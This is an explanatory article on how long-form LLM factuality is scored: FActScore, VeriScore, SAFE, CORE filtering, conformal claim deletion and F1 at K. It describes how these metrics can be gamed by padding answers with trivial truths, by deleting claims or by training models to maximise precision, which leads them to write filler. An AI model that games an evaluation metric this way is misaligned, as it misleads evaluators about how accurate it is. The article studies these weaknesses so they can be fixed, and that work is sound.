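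The figure also penalises answers for being long. In the WildHallucinations comparison, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku had the same share of supported claims, 93.7%, but 39.0% of GPT-3.5's responses were entirely right, compared with 33.2% of Claude 3 Haiku's. Much of the difference is probably due to length, since GPT-3.5 wrote about 22 claims per response across the full set of subjects and Claude 3 Haiku about 27. Refusals contain no false claims, so Zhao, Goyal and colleagues scored them as failures to prevent them from counting as error-free.

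When answers are very long, the per-response error rate barely distinguishes good systems from bad ones. If errors are independent and each response has 60 claims, a system with 5% false claims has a per-response error rate of 95.4%, and one with 10% false claims has a rate of 99.8%. The second system makes twice as many errors, but its rate is less than 5 points higher.

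## How padding with true statements improves the score

Suppose a response has n checked claims, N of them false, and someone adds m true claims to it. The number of false claims stays the same while the total grows:

false-claim share = N ÷ (n + m)

The ordinary answer about Marie Curie makes 10 claims, 2 of them false, so its share of false claims is 20%. Adding 10 obvious truths would halve that share, just as correcting one of the errors would. Adding 30 would lower it to 5% (2 out of 40), with both errors still there. Each extra truth helps less than the one before, and the share never reaches zero. Getting it down to 1% would take 190 added truths.

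The added claims don't have to be certain. Padding lowers the expected share of false claims as long as each added claim's probability of being false is below the share the answer already had. A system that gets a fifth of its claims wrong can improve its score by adding claims that are wrong a tenth of the time.

Padding doesn't lower the per-response error rate. A flawed answer stays flawed, and a clean answer becomes flawed if any added claim is false. If each of 30 added claims has a 0.1% chance of being false, a clean answer has a 3% chance of becoming flawed. At 1% each, the chance is 26%. False alarms from the checker raise the measured rate in the same way, even if all the padding is true.

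When claims are pooled across responses, padding one response with obvious truths can lower the false-claim share for the whole set. Suppose a system writes 99 answers with 10 claims each, 2 of them false, and one answer made of 1,000 obvious truths. The pooled false-claim share is 198 out of 1,990, or about 10%. The average of the 100 answers' shares is 19.8%, because the long answer counts the same as any other.

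A penalty for short answers does not protect the score against padding. FActScore's default penalty applies only to answers with fewer than 10 claims, so the terse answer about Curie could add 8 obvious facts to its 2 true claims and score 100%.

### Biographies that contain almost nothing

Jiang and colleagues tested how much a system could raise its score by padding answers with true statements. Their first prompt asked for something "tautological, obviously true and easily verifiable" about the footballer Adil Rami, repeated in different words. The system replied that Rami is a professional football player, is part of a squad and plays in a league.

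Jiang and colleagues then trained models to write this way when asked for an ordinary biography. For five people, they wrote two kinds of sample text. The uninformative samples make statements that are true of almost anyone, such as that the person has weight or won't live forever. The repetitive samples restate one easy fact, such as Song Kang's degree from Konkuk University, almost twenty times. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, followed these samples to write more texts of both kinds about a new set of people. Jiang and colleagues tuned Mistral and GPT-2 on the generated texts and tested them on 112 people left out of the training data.

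| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, tuned to be uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, tuned to be repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, tuned to be uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, tuned to be repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without CORE, Mistral's uninformative biographies scored 29 points higher than its ordinary ones. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored nearly as high with the same sort of text. Jiang and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 did badly at repetition because a model has to know at least one true fact about a person before it can repeat it.

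Both models are long out of date, but the weakness is in the scoring, and a stronger model should be able to write obvious truths at least as easily.

The uninformative biographies fell short of the nearly 100% one might expect, probably in part because the checker relies on Wikipedia articles, which rarely state that their subject exists or can breathe. Padding of this kind therefore pulls a score towards about 83%, which helps a weak system much more than a strong one. On medical questions, SAFE gave the uninformative answers 83.6% and ordinary Mistral answers 83.4%.

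In another test, Jiang and colleagues padded biographies that they had spoiled with false claims. They took the supported claims from a clean biography, had GPT-3.5 make about half of them false, and had GPT-4o join the results into a readable text. Then they appended sentences from the tuned models. With fewer than ten added sentences, the spoiled biographies overtook the clean ones on FActScore. With CORE, the spoiled biographies' scores stayed fairly stable and never passed those of the clean ones.

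Suppose a spoiled biography has 10 claims, 5 of them false. If the clean version scored 80%, adding 15 obvious truths to the spoiled one is enough to match it (20 out of 25). If the clean version scored only 54%, like the average ordinary biography from Mistral, adding one is enough (6 out of 11). The test is therefore more impressive for biographies of well-known people, where the clean scores are higher.

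### How CORE removes padding

CORE is a filter that runs between the splitter and the checker. It works with any splitter and selects which claims go to the checker.

CORE first looks for duplicates. It compares every pair of claims using an entailment model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another. If either claim follows from the other, CORE can keep only one of them. For example, "Rami plays football" follows from "Rami is a professional footballer", so the two can't both count. The entailment model also compares each claim with the sentence it came from, and CORE requires a set proportion of the claims it keeps to follow from their sentences. This limits the damage when the splitter produces claims that aren't in the answer.

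Next, CORE gives each claim a weight that reflects how surprising it is:

weight = −log P(claim | obvious statements)

For biographies, Jiang and colleagues wrote nine obvious statements, which they call bleached claims, for example that the person exists, breathes, is famous or has some abilities. Another model estimates how probable each claim in the biography is given each of these statements, and CORE uses the highest estimate. With natural logarithms, a probability of 99% gives a weight of 0.01, and a probability of 2% gives 3.9. CORE then subtracts a small constant, which is meant to give claims that follow from an obvious statement a negative weight.

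Finally, an optimiser picks the set of claims with the highest total weight that obeys the rules on duplicates and faithfulness. Claims with negative weights reduce the total, so the optimiser leaves them out unless the faithfulness rule requires them. The checker then examines the chosen claims, and precision is the share it marks as supported. Each chosen claim counts equally towards precision, whatever its weight.

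If these steps work as intended on the padded answer about Curie, they remove the ten obvious truths and leave the original ten claims, so precision falls from 90% back to 80%.

The weights also determine which of several overlapping claims CORE keeps. A splitter might turn a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into four claims: that he was a pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and that he held that position in 1969. Each follows from the next, so CORE can keep only one. The choice would be arbitrary if the weights were equal, but with weights for surprise, CORE should pick the most detailed claim because it is the least probable.

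This rule also blocks the trick of listing every possible answer to a question the system can't answer. If a response states that a coin landed heads and that it landed tails, one of the two claims is true and precision is 50%. CORE selects the combined claim that the coin landed both heads and tails, which is very improbable and false, so precision is 0%.

Preferring detailed claims removes partial credit from honest answers too. Suppose a response gives the wrong year for Collins's mission. Checking the four claims separately gives a precision of 75%, while checking the single detailed claim gives 0%. This may partly explain why CORE lowered the score of Mistral's ordinary biographies from 54.0% to 49.6%.

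### What gets past the filter

With CORE, the tuned models' text scored below ordinary text in every comparison that Jiang and colleagues ran, but the margin varied a lot. With the Russell-style splitter, which divides text more finely, ordinary Mistral biographies scored 48.3% and uninformative ones 43.6%. On medical questions, ordinary answers scored 71.3% and uninformative ones 4.2%. However, CORE also lowered the ordinary answers' score by 12 points, and some of those answers presumably deserved the points they lost.

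The list of obvious statements can cause errors. It includes claims that the person is famous and that they are a star, neither of which is true of most people with a Wikipedia page. If a biography calls an obscure botanist famous, CORE may discard that mistake as too obvious to check. An evaluator also needs a suitable list for each subject area, though a language model can draft one.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that CORE may not stop every kind of manipulation and that it depends on the accuracy of its entailment models. They got nearly identical scores with other entailment models, with correlations of 0.98 or more, but they ran that comparison on ordinary biographies, where there is less padding to detect. They also evaluated CORE by how its scores behaved and did not ask people to judge which claims were informative.

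A larger gap is that CORE can give a high weight to true, specific statements that are off the subject, such as facts about somebody else or about the history of a profession. This happens because CORE measures surprise against generic statements about a person. Jiang and colleagues suggest multiplying the weight by a relevance judgment, which sets it to zero when the statement isn't relevant to the question.

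*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), which covers systems that answer from supplied documents, describes a simpler filter. Its vacuity test checks each sentence against the question alone, to catch statements that are true regardless of the documents. The test needs no list of obvious statements, but it may not catch an irrelevant fact that the question doesn't imply. Another approach is to weight claims by importance, which Wanner and colleagues distinguish from CORE's filtering in their 2025 paper on important claims.

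### Filler in recent evaluations

A newer paper, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), looks at models that nobody had tuned to pad. The researchers compared an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with versions they had trained using five published methods for improving factuality. They scored all the models with VeriScore, then again after another language model had removed claims that didn't address the request.

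The study uses the word "filler" for claims that are supported but irrelevant. Filler overlaps with padding but is not quite the same, because an irrelevant fact can still be new to the reader. For each model that wrote at length, 36% to 46% of the biographies contained filler. One of the five methods produced answers of only a few words, which left almost no room for it.

The table shows the precision of the others, before and after the relevance filter, on biographies and on general requests for facts.

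| Model | Biographies | Biographies, filtered | General requests | General requests, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |

The filter changes how the models rank on precision. On biographies, the untrained model ranks highest before filtering and second lowest after it. On general requests, FactGRPO goes from first to joint last. Most of the differences between models are not statistically significant, so the ranking is uncertain. The evidence for a drop is stronger, because the filter lowers every model's precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general requests.

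These drops probably overstate the amount of filler. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. On the claims where they agreed, the language model was right about 99% of those it kept as relevant but only 55% of those it removed as irrelevant. According to Amatya and colleagues, Song and colleagues left a relevance check out of VeriScore because they had found that SAFE's check removed too many verifiable claims. An evaluator has to either give credit for filler or filter it out and lose some good claims.

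Some answers look a lot like padding. One model trained with FactGRPO, asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, replied that it had no information about him. It then explained what garden designers do, such as considering climate and soil, and more than 93% of the claims in its answer had support. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the same model wrote mostly about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa. Such claims count against an answer under the original FActScore rules, but a checker that only compares claims with search results will accept them.

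VeriScore also credited repeated claims. In a biography of Jessie Mae Brown Beavers, it credited the claim that she was "a community leader" and then the same claim with "an" in place of "a". In an answer about the singer Mindy Smith, it credited bare song titles as claims.

Training a model to maximize precision can also lead it to write more filler, as happened in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) when the reward covered precision alone. F1 at K also rewards true filler until the response has K true claims.

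A system can also raise its precision by being vague. An answer that says Curie won a prize in the 1900s is less likely to be wrong than one that names the year and the field, and it may contain just as many claims. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) uses the number of claims as a measure of detail but acknowledges that this doesn't measure how informative they are. When two annotators rated the detail in a set of generated answers from 0 to 2, ignoring accuracy, the average was 0.95 and only 37% of the ratings were a 2. The study treats vagueness as a legitimate strategy for a model that is short of facts, and it can be if the alternative is a wrong date, but precision alone can't distinguish a careful vague answer from an empty one.

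Tests of automatic checkers often focus on whether they notice new errors. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), for example, alters answers and checks whether the score falls, but it leaves open whether changes that keep the facts intact can fool a checker. Padding is one such change, and an evaluator could test its effect by adding 30 obvious truths to a set of already scored answers and rescoring them.

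### The same weakness in statistics

Statisticians face a version of this problem when they test many hypotheses at once. A geneticist might test 1,000 genes for a link to a disease and announce the ones that pass. Each announced gene is called a discovery, and a false discovery if it has no such link.

Researchers traditionally limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of making even one false discovery. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed instead limiting the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of false discoveries among all discoveries. Limiting this rate lets researchers detect more of the real effects. Verhoeven et al. (2005) present both definitions for ecologists.

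If a claim corresponds to a discovery and a response to a batch of tests, then the per-response error rate corresponds to the family-wise error rate, and the average share of false claims per response corresponds to the false discovery rate. The proportion of false discoveries is 0 when a batch has no false discoveries and at most 1 otherwise, so the false discovery rate cannot exceed the family-wise error rate. Likewise, the average share of false claims cannot exceed the per-response error rate.

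Adding true discoveries can also dilute the proportion of false ones. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) quotes a 2001 paper by Finner and Roters on what they called "cheating with FDR". Suppose an experimenter wants to reject one particular hypothesis and has promised to keep the false discovery rate at or below 5%. If the hypothesis is tested alone, its chance of being wrongly rejected can be at most 5%, because a wrong rejection would make every discovery false. The experimenter then adds a second hypothesis that is false and certain to be rejected. Wrongly rejecting the first now makes only half of the discoveries false, so the chance of doing so can rise to 10% without breaking the promise.

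If j correct rejections are certain and one other hypothesis is tested, the false discovery rate is the chance of wrongly rejecting that hypothesis divided by j + 1. With nine certain rejections, a test could have a 50% chance of error on the hypothesis that matters and still keep the rate at 5%.

If a language model includes a guess that has a 50% chance of being false among nine claims that are certain to be true, the expected share of false claims in its answer is 5%. A developer who has to keep that share below a limit could pad answers with true statements to allow riskier claims, as well as to hide existing errors.

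Adding rejections that are certain to be correct doesn't lower the family-wise error rate. In the example with nine such rejections, the chance of at least one false discovery is still 50%. Adding hypotheses even makes each test stricter under the Bonferroni correction, a common way of limiting the family-wise rate, because the correction divides the permitted error among all the tests. With ten hypotheses and a 5% limit, each one has to pass at 0.5%.

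The analogy is imperfect because padding is easier for a language model than for an experimenter. An experimenter who wants to cheat has to find a hypothesis that is certain to be rejected and include it in the study, where a reviewer might question it. A language model can state an obvious truth in any sentence, and an evaluator who sees only the final percentage won't notice.

One alternative is the local false discovery rate, which Efron and colleagues introduced in 2001. It estimates the chance that each discovery is false from the strength of its own evidence, so a doubtful discovery doesn't look safer because others on the list are certain. The equivalent for a language model would be an error probability for each claim, so the guess in the example would stay at 50% however many true statements surrounded it.

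## How short answers and deleted claims improve the score

Deleting claims can lower both the false-claim share and the per-response error rate, while padding lowers only the false-claim share. The ordinary answer about Marie Curie has 10 claims, 2 of them false. If we delete five claims, including both false ones, the false-claim share falls from 20% to 0% and the answer no longer counts as flawed. If we delete one false claim and four true ones, the share stays at 20%. If we delete five true claims, it doubles to 40%.

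The false-claim share therefore improves only if the deleted claims are false more often than the ones that remain. The per-response error rate can improve even when claims are deleted at random, because deleting a claim can turn a flawed answer into a clean one but never the reverse, as long as the remaining claims keep their meaning. If someone picked the five claims at random, the answer would have no false claims 22% of the time, while its expected false-claim share would still be 20%.

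### Why shorter answers are more accurate

Writing less works better than deleting claims at random if the system puts the claims it is most likely to get right first. GPT-4o seems to do this. When Zhao, Liu and colleagues raised the requested length of its biographies from 100 to 500 words and changed nothing else, precision fell by 4 points to 90.5%. More than half of that drop came with the first 100 extra words.

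These averages understate how much less accurate the added claims are. Suppose a 500-word biography has five times as many claims as a 100-word one, and a fifth of them are as accurate as the short biography's. About 10.5% of the other four fifths must then be false, almost twice the short biography's 5.5%.

The checker may explain some of the decline. It compared each claim with a Wikipedia page and ran a Google search only for claims the page didn't support. On 786 claims, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 89% of the time, compared with 84% for SAFE and 70% for FActScore's checker. Its 11% disagreement rate is larger than the 4-point fall in precision. Longer biographies probably contain more obscure details, which a search is less likely to confirm even when they are true.

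Zhao, Liu and colleagues think the model runs out of facts it knows well. A rival explanation is that early errors cause later ones. To test whether long text is itself a problem, they had GPT-4o write between 100 and 500 words about a person's early or personal life, then 200 words about the person's career. The career section's precision stayed at about 92.5% however much text came before it, so neither the length of the earlier text nor the errors in it lowered precision much.

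Splitting the same number of words between two parts of a person's life helped. This fits the idea that the model runs out of facts, but errors also have less room to spread in a 200-word section than in a 400-word one. Mistakes planted in opening sentences did little harm to the rest of the biography, and neighbouring errors were only weakly correlated, which is better evidence against the idea that errors spread.

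One of the study's examples doesn't quite fit either account, because the longer answer made an error about something the shorter one also covered. In a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that he served as Chief Justice in Andhra Pradesh from February 2010. In the 200-word version, it put his elevation in 2009, which Zhao, Liu and colleagues mark as an error.

The study used one model, now about two years old, and inferred the model's knowledge from its output. It covered only descriptive text, where early errors probably do less damage than in an explanation that builds on them. Still, if a model's extra claims are its least reliable, a developer can improve its score by making it stop sooner, and training can have the same effect.

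### Answers with no claims

An answer may contain no claims, either because the system refused to answer or because a filter deleted everything it wrote. The false-claim share is then undefined. The per-response error rate counts the answer as error-free, but F1 at K gives it zero because it contains no true claims.

An evaluator needs a rule for scoring refusals. Suppose a system refuses 40 of 100 questions. Its other 60 answers have an average precision of 90%, and 15 of them contain an error.

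| Rule for answers with no claims | Average precision | Per-response error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 90% | 25% |
| Count them as perfect | 94% | 15% |
| Count them as failures | 54% | 55% |

Evaluations differ in how they score answers that make no claims. FActScore excludes refusals, and WildHallucinations counts them as failures. Methods that delete claims to meet a statistical guarantee usually count an empty answer as perfect. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticise this last rule because it lets heavy deletion inflate the score. They suggest reporting the share of answers that still contain a claim, and measuring accuracy only on those answers.

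Excluding empty answers lets a system raise its score by answering only easy questions. Counting them as failures prevents this but penalises a system for refusing when it has no reliable information. Chen and colleagues gave their models reference material that contained the answer, so in their tests an empty reply was a failure.

### Deleting claims with a guarantee

A developer can limit the per-response error rate by choosing which claims to delete. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) adapted conformal prediction to do this. The method uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a known chance of error, whatever model produced the examples.

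The developer first chooses α, the acceptable chance that a filtered answer still contains an error. A language model splits each answer into claims, and a scoring method gives every claim a confidence score. Mohri and Hashimoto's best method had GPT-4 answer the same question five more times and counted how many of the new answers contained the claim.

Next comes calibration, which needs a set of answers with a true or false label on every claim. For each answer, the developer finds the highest score given to a false claim. Deleting every claim at or below that score would leave only true ones. Suppose there are nine labelled answers, and the highest-scoring false claims in them have these scores, in order:

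0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90

With n labelled answers, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), with the position rounded up. For α = 0.2, that is position 8, where the score is 0.70. The system then deletes every claim in a new answer that scores 0.70 or less, and a language model joins the remaining claims into readable text.

If the new question comes from the same source as the nine labelled ones, the highest score among the false claims in its answer is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. In eight of those places, it is no higher than 0.70, so the filter removes every false claim. The chance that everything left is correct is therefore 80%, or 1 − α. In general, this chance is guaranteed to be at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

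A stricter target can make the filter delete more claims. For α = 0.1 the threshold moves to position 9, and one confidently stated error in the labelled set raises it from 0.70 to 0.90. For α = 0.05 the formula gives position 10, which doesn't exist, so the filter has to delete every claim in every answer. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 labelled answers.

Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 of GPT-4's answers by hand for each of three tasks. They split each set in half 1,000 times, each time calibrating on one half and measuring accuracy on the other. On average, accuracy closely matched the target, but it varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 points. A developer who calibrates once on a small set and aims for 80% accuracy could easily end up nearer 70%.

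### How many claims survive

Filtering raised the share of GPT-4's biographies that were entirely correct from about 25% to about 80%, and removed around half of the claims. Mohri and Hashimoto gained about 15 points of accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, by removing a quarter of the claims. They gained about as much on mathematics problems by removing a tenth.

Later studies found that filtering deleted a much larger share of claims. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, filtered GPT-3.5's answers to medical questions at α = 0.1. Mohri and Hashimoto's scoring method kept 24% of the claims. A combination of four scoring methods, weighted to keep as many claims as possible, kept 39%.

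Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, compared both methods with their own at three values of α. The share of claims kept was:

| Task and method | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, Mohri and Hashimoto | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Medical questions, Cherian and colleagues | 56% | 31% | 18% |
| Medical questions, Noh and colleagues | 71% | 50% | 30% |
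| Biographies, Mohri and Hashimoto | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Biographies, Cherian and colleagues | 19% | 11% | 6% |
| Biographies, Noh and colleagues | 43% | 25% | 13% |

Every method came within two points of its accuracy target, so the table mostly compares how many claims each one deleted to get there. Even the best method deleted half of the medical claims for a 90% guarantee.

The figure is 2% here but about half in Mohri and Hashimoto's own test on biographies. Noh and colleagues ran the older method as a baseline for their own, on answers mainly from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Labelling errors may also contribute to the gap. If a checker marks a true, confidently stated claim as false, that claim raises the calibration threshold. If this happens in more than a share α of the labelled answers, the filter deletes nearly everything.

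How many claims survive also depends on how well the scores separate true claims from false ones. The full answer about Curie has 27 true claims and 3 false ones. Perfect scores would rank the false claims last, so the filter could keep all 27 true ones. With random scores, only about 7 true claims on average would rank above the highest false one. Real scores fall between the two. As a baseline, Mohri and Hashimoto also tried scoring claims by their position in the answer, so that the filter deletes the last claims first.

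Some loss of content is unavoidable even when a system's uncertainty estimates are exact. If each claim has a 99% chance of being true, independently of the others, an answer with 10 claims has a 90% chance of containing no false claims. An eleventh claim lowers that chance below 90%, and a 95% target allows only 5 claims. Noh and colleagues' filter applies this arithmetic, starting with the most probable claim, multiplying in the probability of each further claim, and stopping when the product falls below a calibrated threshold.

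Cherian and colleagues also tried limiting how many claims were deleted and letting the guarantee vary. For each medical question, they estimated the accuracy level at which at least 70% of the claims would survive, and reported that level to the reader. It ranged from 50% to 85%. For an answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting almost everything, while a 63% guarantee kept nearly the whole answer. On biographies, where the scores were worse at identifying errors, they allowed up to three false claims per answer. Noh and colleagues object that a doctor or lawyer needs a fixed guarantee. When they ran the varying version on biographies, it kept 26% of the claims and left 72% of answers free of errors, while their own method kept 28% of the claims and left 90% of answers free of errors.

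### What the guarantee allows

The guarantee limits how often a filtered answer contains an error, and an empty answer contains none. A filter that deleted all ten claims from the ordinary answer about Curie would therefore satisfy the guarantee at any α, as would one that kept only "Curie was a physicist". A filter could also meet a 90% target by returning nothing for 90 questions out of 100, even if the other ten answers all contained errors.

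Real filters aren't that perverse, but strict ones do return many empty answers. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, applied the method to GPT-6 Luna, which could run up to three searches before answering. They used 60 questions from each of three datasets, and repeatedly split each set into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. They give a formula that separates empty answers from good ones:

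share counted as fully supported = share empty + share non-empty × share of non-empty answers that are fully supported

For GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, their results and this formula give:

| Target | Non-empty answers | Claims kept | Counted as fully supported | Non-empty and fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 65% | 65% |
| 80% | 79% | 63% | 83% | 62% |
| 90% | 51% | 36% | 92% | 43% |
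| 95% | 17% | 11% | 98% | 15% |

At the 95% target, the filter appears to raise accuracy from 65% to 98%, but the share of questions that got a usable, fully supported answer fell from 65% to 15%. Of the non-empty answers, 11% still contained an unsupported claim, so those answers alone missed the target. The filter met the target overall because it applies to all answers together, and empty answers count as accurate.

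The results were better on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where 51% of the answers survived filtering at the 95% target and 96% of those were fully supported. The samples are small, though, and GPT-6 Luna checked its own claims. With 30 labelled answers, a 95% target sets the threshold at the highest-scoring false claim in the calibration set, so one unusual answer can decide how much the filter deletes.

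The guarantee is also an average over questions. For biographies with an 80% target, Noh and colleagues found that Mohri and Hashimoto's filter produced clean answers for 85% of the most viewed subjects and 74% of the least viewed. Someone who asks mainly about obscure people therefore gets less protection than the target suggests. Setting a separate threshold for each group of subjects fixes this, but Cherian and colleagues found that it deletes more claims about rarely viewed subjects.

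The guarantee can fail if new questions or answers differ from the labelled ones. Chen and colleagues calibrated a filter on labelled claims from GPT-4 and applied it to text from a small open model. Accuracy fell below the target, most of all on mathematics. In another test, they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and accuracy dropped sharply. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set restored accuracy, but the filter then left many more answers empty.

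Deleting claims can also change what an answer conveys. When Mohri and Hashimoto asked GPT-4 about John Estes, it listed a blues guitarist, a Texas politician, an American football player and a screenwriter, and said it couldn't tell which one they meant. The filter kept only the guitarist. Every remaining claim was true, but a reader who wanted the football player would learn about the wrong man and have no sign that there were others.

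### Limiting the false-claim share and other alternatives

Some methods limit the share of false claims among the claims left after deletion, so a long answer can still contain a few errors. *IntroConformal* (2026), which covers models that answer questions about images, sets a threshold so that on average at least 83% of the remaining claims are correct. In the full answer about Curie, 90% of the claims are correct, so similar answers would meet that standard without any deletions.

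A limit on the share of false claims is harder to calibrate than a limit on the number of errors. A stricter threshold can't add an error to an answer, but it can raise the false-claim share by deleting true claims, as when the ordinary answer went from 20% to 40%. Cherian and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the loss never rises as claims are deleted. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) treats the false-claim share as a separate, non-monotonic loss. Mohri and Hashimoto accepted a threshold for a labelled answer only if every stricter threshold also met the limit, but they found little benefit in tolerating some false claims.

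Other methods change the answer instead of deleting parts of it. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) samples whole answers and favours those whose claims have high combined confidence scores. The sampled answers were more useful than filtered ones, especially when claims depended on each other, as in a calculation, where deleting one step can make the next one meaningless.

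*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) rewrites doubtful claims to be less specific, for example by giving a decade instead of a year. The paper reports a clear trade-off between accuracy and detail on two sets of short factual questions. Neither claim retention nor precision would measure that loss of detail.

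## F1 at K and other measures that reward coverage

A filter that deletes nine of an answer's ten claims can leave it free of errors. The false-claim share and the per-response error rate don't account for the lost information, but F1 at K does because it also rewards coverage.

### Recall at K and the harmonic mean

Recall normally means the share of relevant items that a search finds. A librarian who finds 8 of the 10 books on a subject has a recall of 80%. This needs a complete list, and *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) points out that in most cases nobody can list every claim an ideal long answer should contain. Recall at K replaces the list with a number:

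recall at K = true claims ÷ K, but never more than 1

K is the number of true claims the evaluator assumes a reader wants. If K is 20, an answer with 8 true claims has a recall of 40%, and answers with 20 or 27 true claims both have a recall of 100%. The score is then:

F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall at K ÷ (precision + recall at K)

An answer with no true claims scores 0.

This way of averaging two numbers is called the harmonic mean, and the result stays close to the smaller one. For K = 10, the terse answer about Marie Curie has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%. The ordinary average is 60%, but the harmonic mean is 33%. The harmonic mean can't be more than twice the smaller number, so perfect precision can't make up for very low recall.

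The formula becomes simpler if we write it in terms of claims. For an answer with up to K true claims, it is:

F1 at K = 2 × true claims ÷ (all claims + K)

For an answer with more than K true claims, recall is 1 and K drops out:

F1 at K = 2 × true claims ÷ (all claims + true claims)

The four answers about Curie score as follows:

| Answer | Claims | True | Precision | F1 at 10 | F1 at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
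| Ordinary | 10 | 8 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Padded | 20 | 18 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Terse | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Full | 30 | 27 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The terse answer has the best precision and the worst F1 at K. The same thing happened in the comparison by Amatya and colleagues, where the model that answered in a few words had the highest precision on biographies, 37%, but an F1 at 20 of only 0.04.

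At K = 10, the padded answer ties with the full answer because both have 90% precision and more than ten true claims. At K = 20, it scores slightly below the full answer but far above the ordinary answer, which contains the same information as the padded one.

Evaluators usually calculate F1 at K for each response and then average the scores, as *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. Readers therefore can't calculate the published score from the average precision and recall. The untrained model in Amatya and colleagues' study averaged 35.1% precision and 47.2% recall on biographies. The harmonic mean of those figures is 0.40, but the published F1 at K is 0.37. Readers also can't calculate recall from the average number of true claims. The model averaged 12 true claims per biography, which is 60% of K, but its recall was lower because true claims beyond the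 twentieth in one biography can't make up for a shortage in another.

### SAFE and LongFact

F1 at K comes from *Long-form factuality in large language models*, a 2024 paper by Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind and other institutions. The paper also introduced SAFE, the checker that looks up claims through Google, and LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers. According to The Decoder, GPT-4 wrote all 2,280 LongFact questions, which cover 38 topics. Some ask about objects and others about concepts.

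SAFE splits a response into claims, rewrites each one to make sense on its own, and discards any that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, a language model writes a search query, reads the results and repeats the process, five times by default. It then decides whether the results support the claim. When Zhao, Liu and colleagues ran SAFE without parallel processing, it took almost 29 minutes and cost about $0.49 per response. They also found that many of its searches returned the same results.

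VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports that SAFE agreed with crowdsourced human raters on 72% of about 16,000 claims. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. If that sample was typical, SAFE was wrong on about 7% of all the claims in cases where it disagreed with the raters, and it may also have been wrong on some claims where they agreed. SAFE was also about 20 times cheaper than the raters.

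Wei and colleagues called this performance superhuman. Gary Marcus, a researcher and frequent critic of claims about AI, objected that this might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker, since the study had not compared SAFE with professional fact-checkers. Song and colleagues point out that Wei and colleagues validated SAFE only on the FActScore biographies. Biographies are unusually easy to check, so the agreement figure is weaker evidence of SAFE's accuracy on LongFact's questions about concepts.

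*FactAlign* (2024) follows Wei and colleagues in adding a request for as many details and examples as possible to each LongFact question, and it sets K to 100. Few people add such a request to their own questions, so a K chosen for these answers would be much too high for most conversations.

With K that high, the score also changes little when the error rate changes. Amatya and colleagues compared FactAlign's released model with the model its developers started from. Both wrote about 46 claims per response. Precision rose from 67.5% to 73.0%, but F1 at 100 rose only from 0.41 to 0.44. A response with 46 claims, all true, would score 0.63.

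### How evaluators choose K

Papers usually define K by how many facts a reader needs. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* defines it as the number of supported facts a user wants, and *FactReasoner* (2025) as the number required for full recall. In practice, evaluators tend to base K on how many claims models make. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) reports that Wei and colleagues used the median number of claims that a group of models produced.

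VeriScore follows the same approach but sets K separately for each type of question. Song and colleagues collected responses from 16 models and set K to the median number of checkable claims per response. K was 32 for LongFact, 26 for biographies and 24 for continuations of recent non-fiction books. It was 21 for each of two sets of Reddit questions and 11 for conversations that ChatGPT users had shared.

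If a response has exactly K claims, its recall and F1 at K both equal its precision. For example, the ordinary answer about Curie has a precision of 80% and an F1 of 0.80 at K = 10. A response with more than K claims usually scores above its precision, and one with fewer scores below it.

*Only Say What You Know* also uses VeriScore but sets K to the median number of supported claims, so about half of the responses in the group reach full recall. This K is lower than one based on all claims. A response with 80% precision and full recall scores 0.89. VeriScore figures from two studies can therefore differ because one set K using all claims and the other using only supported claims.

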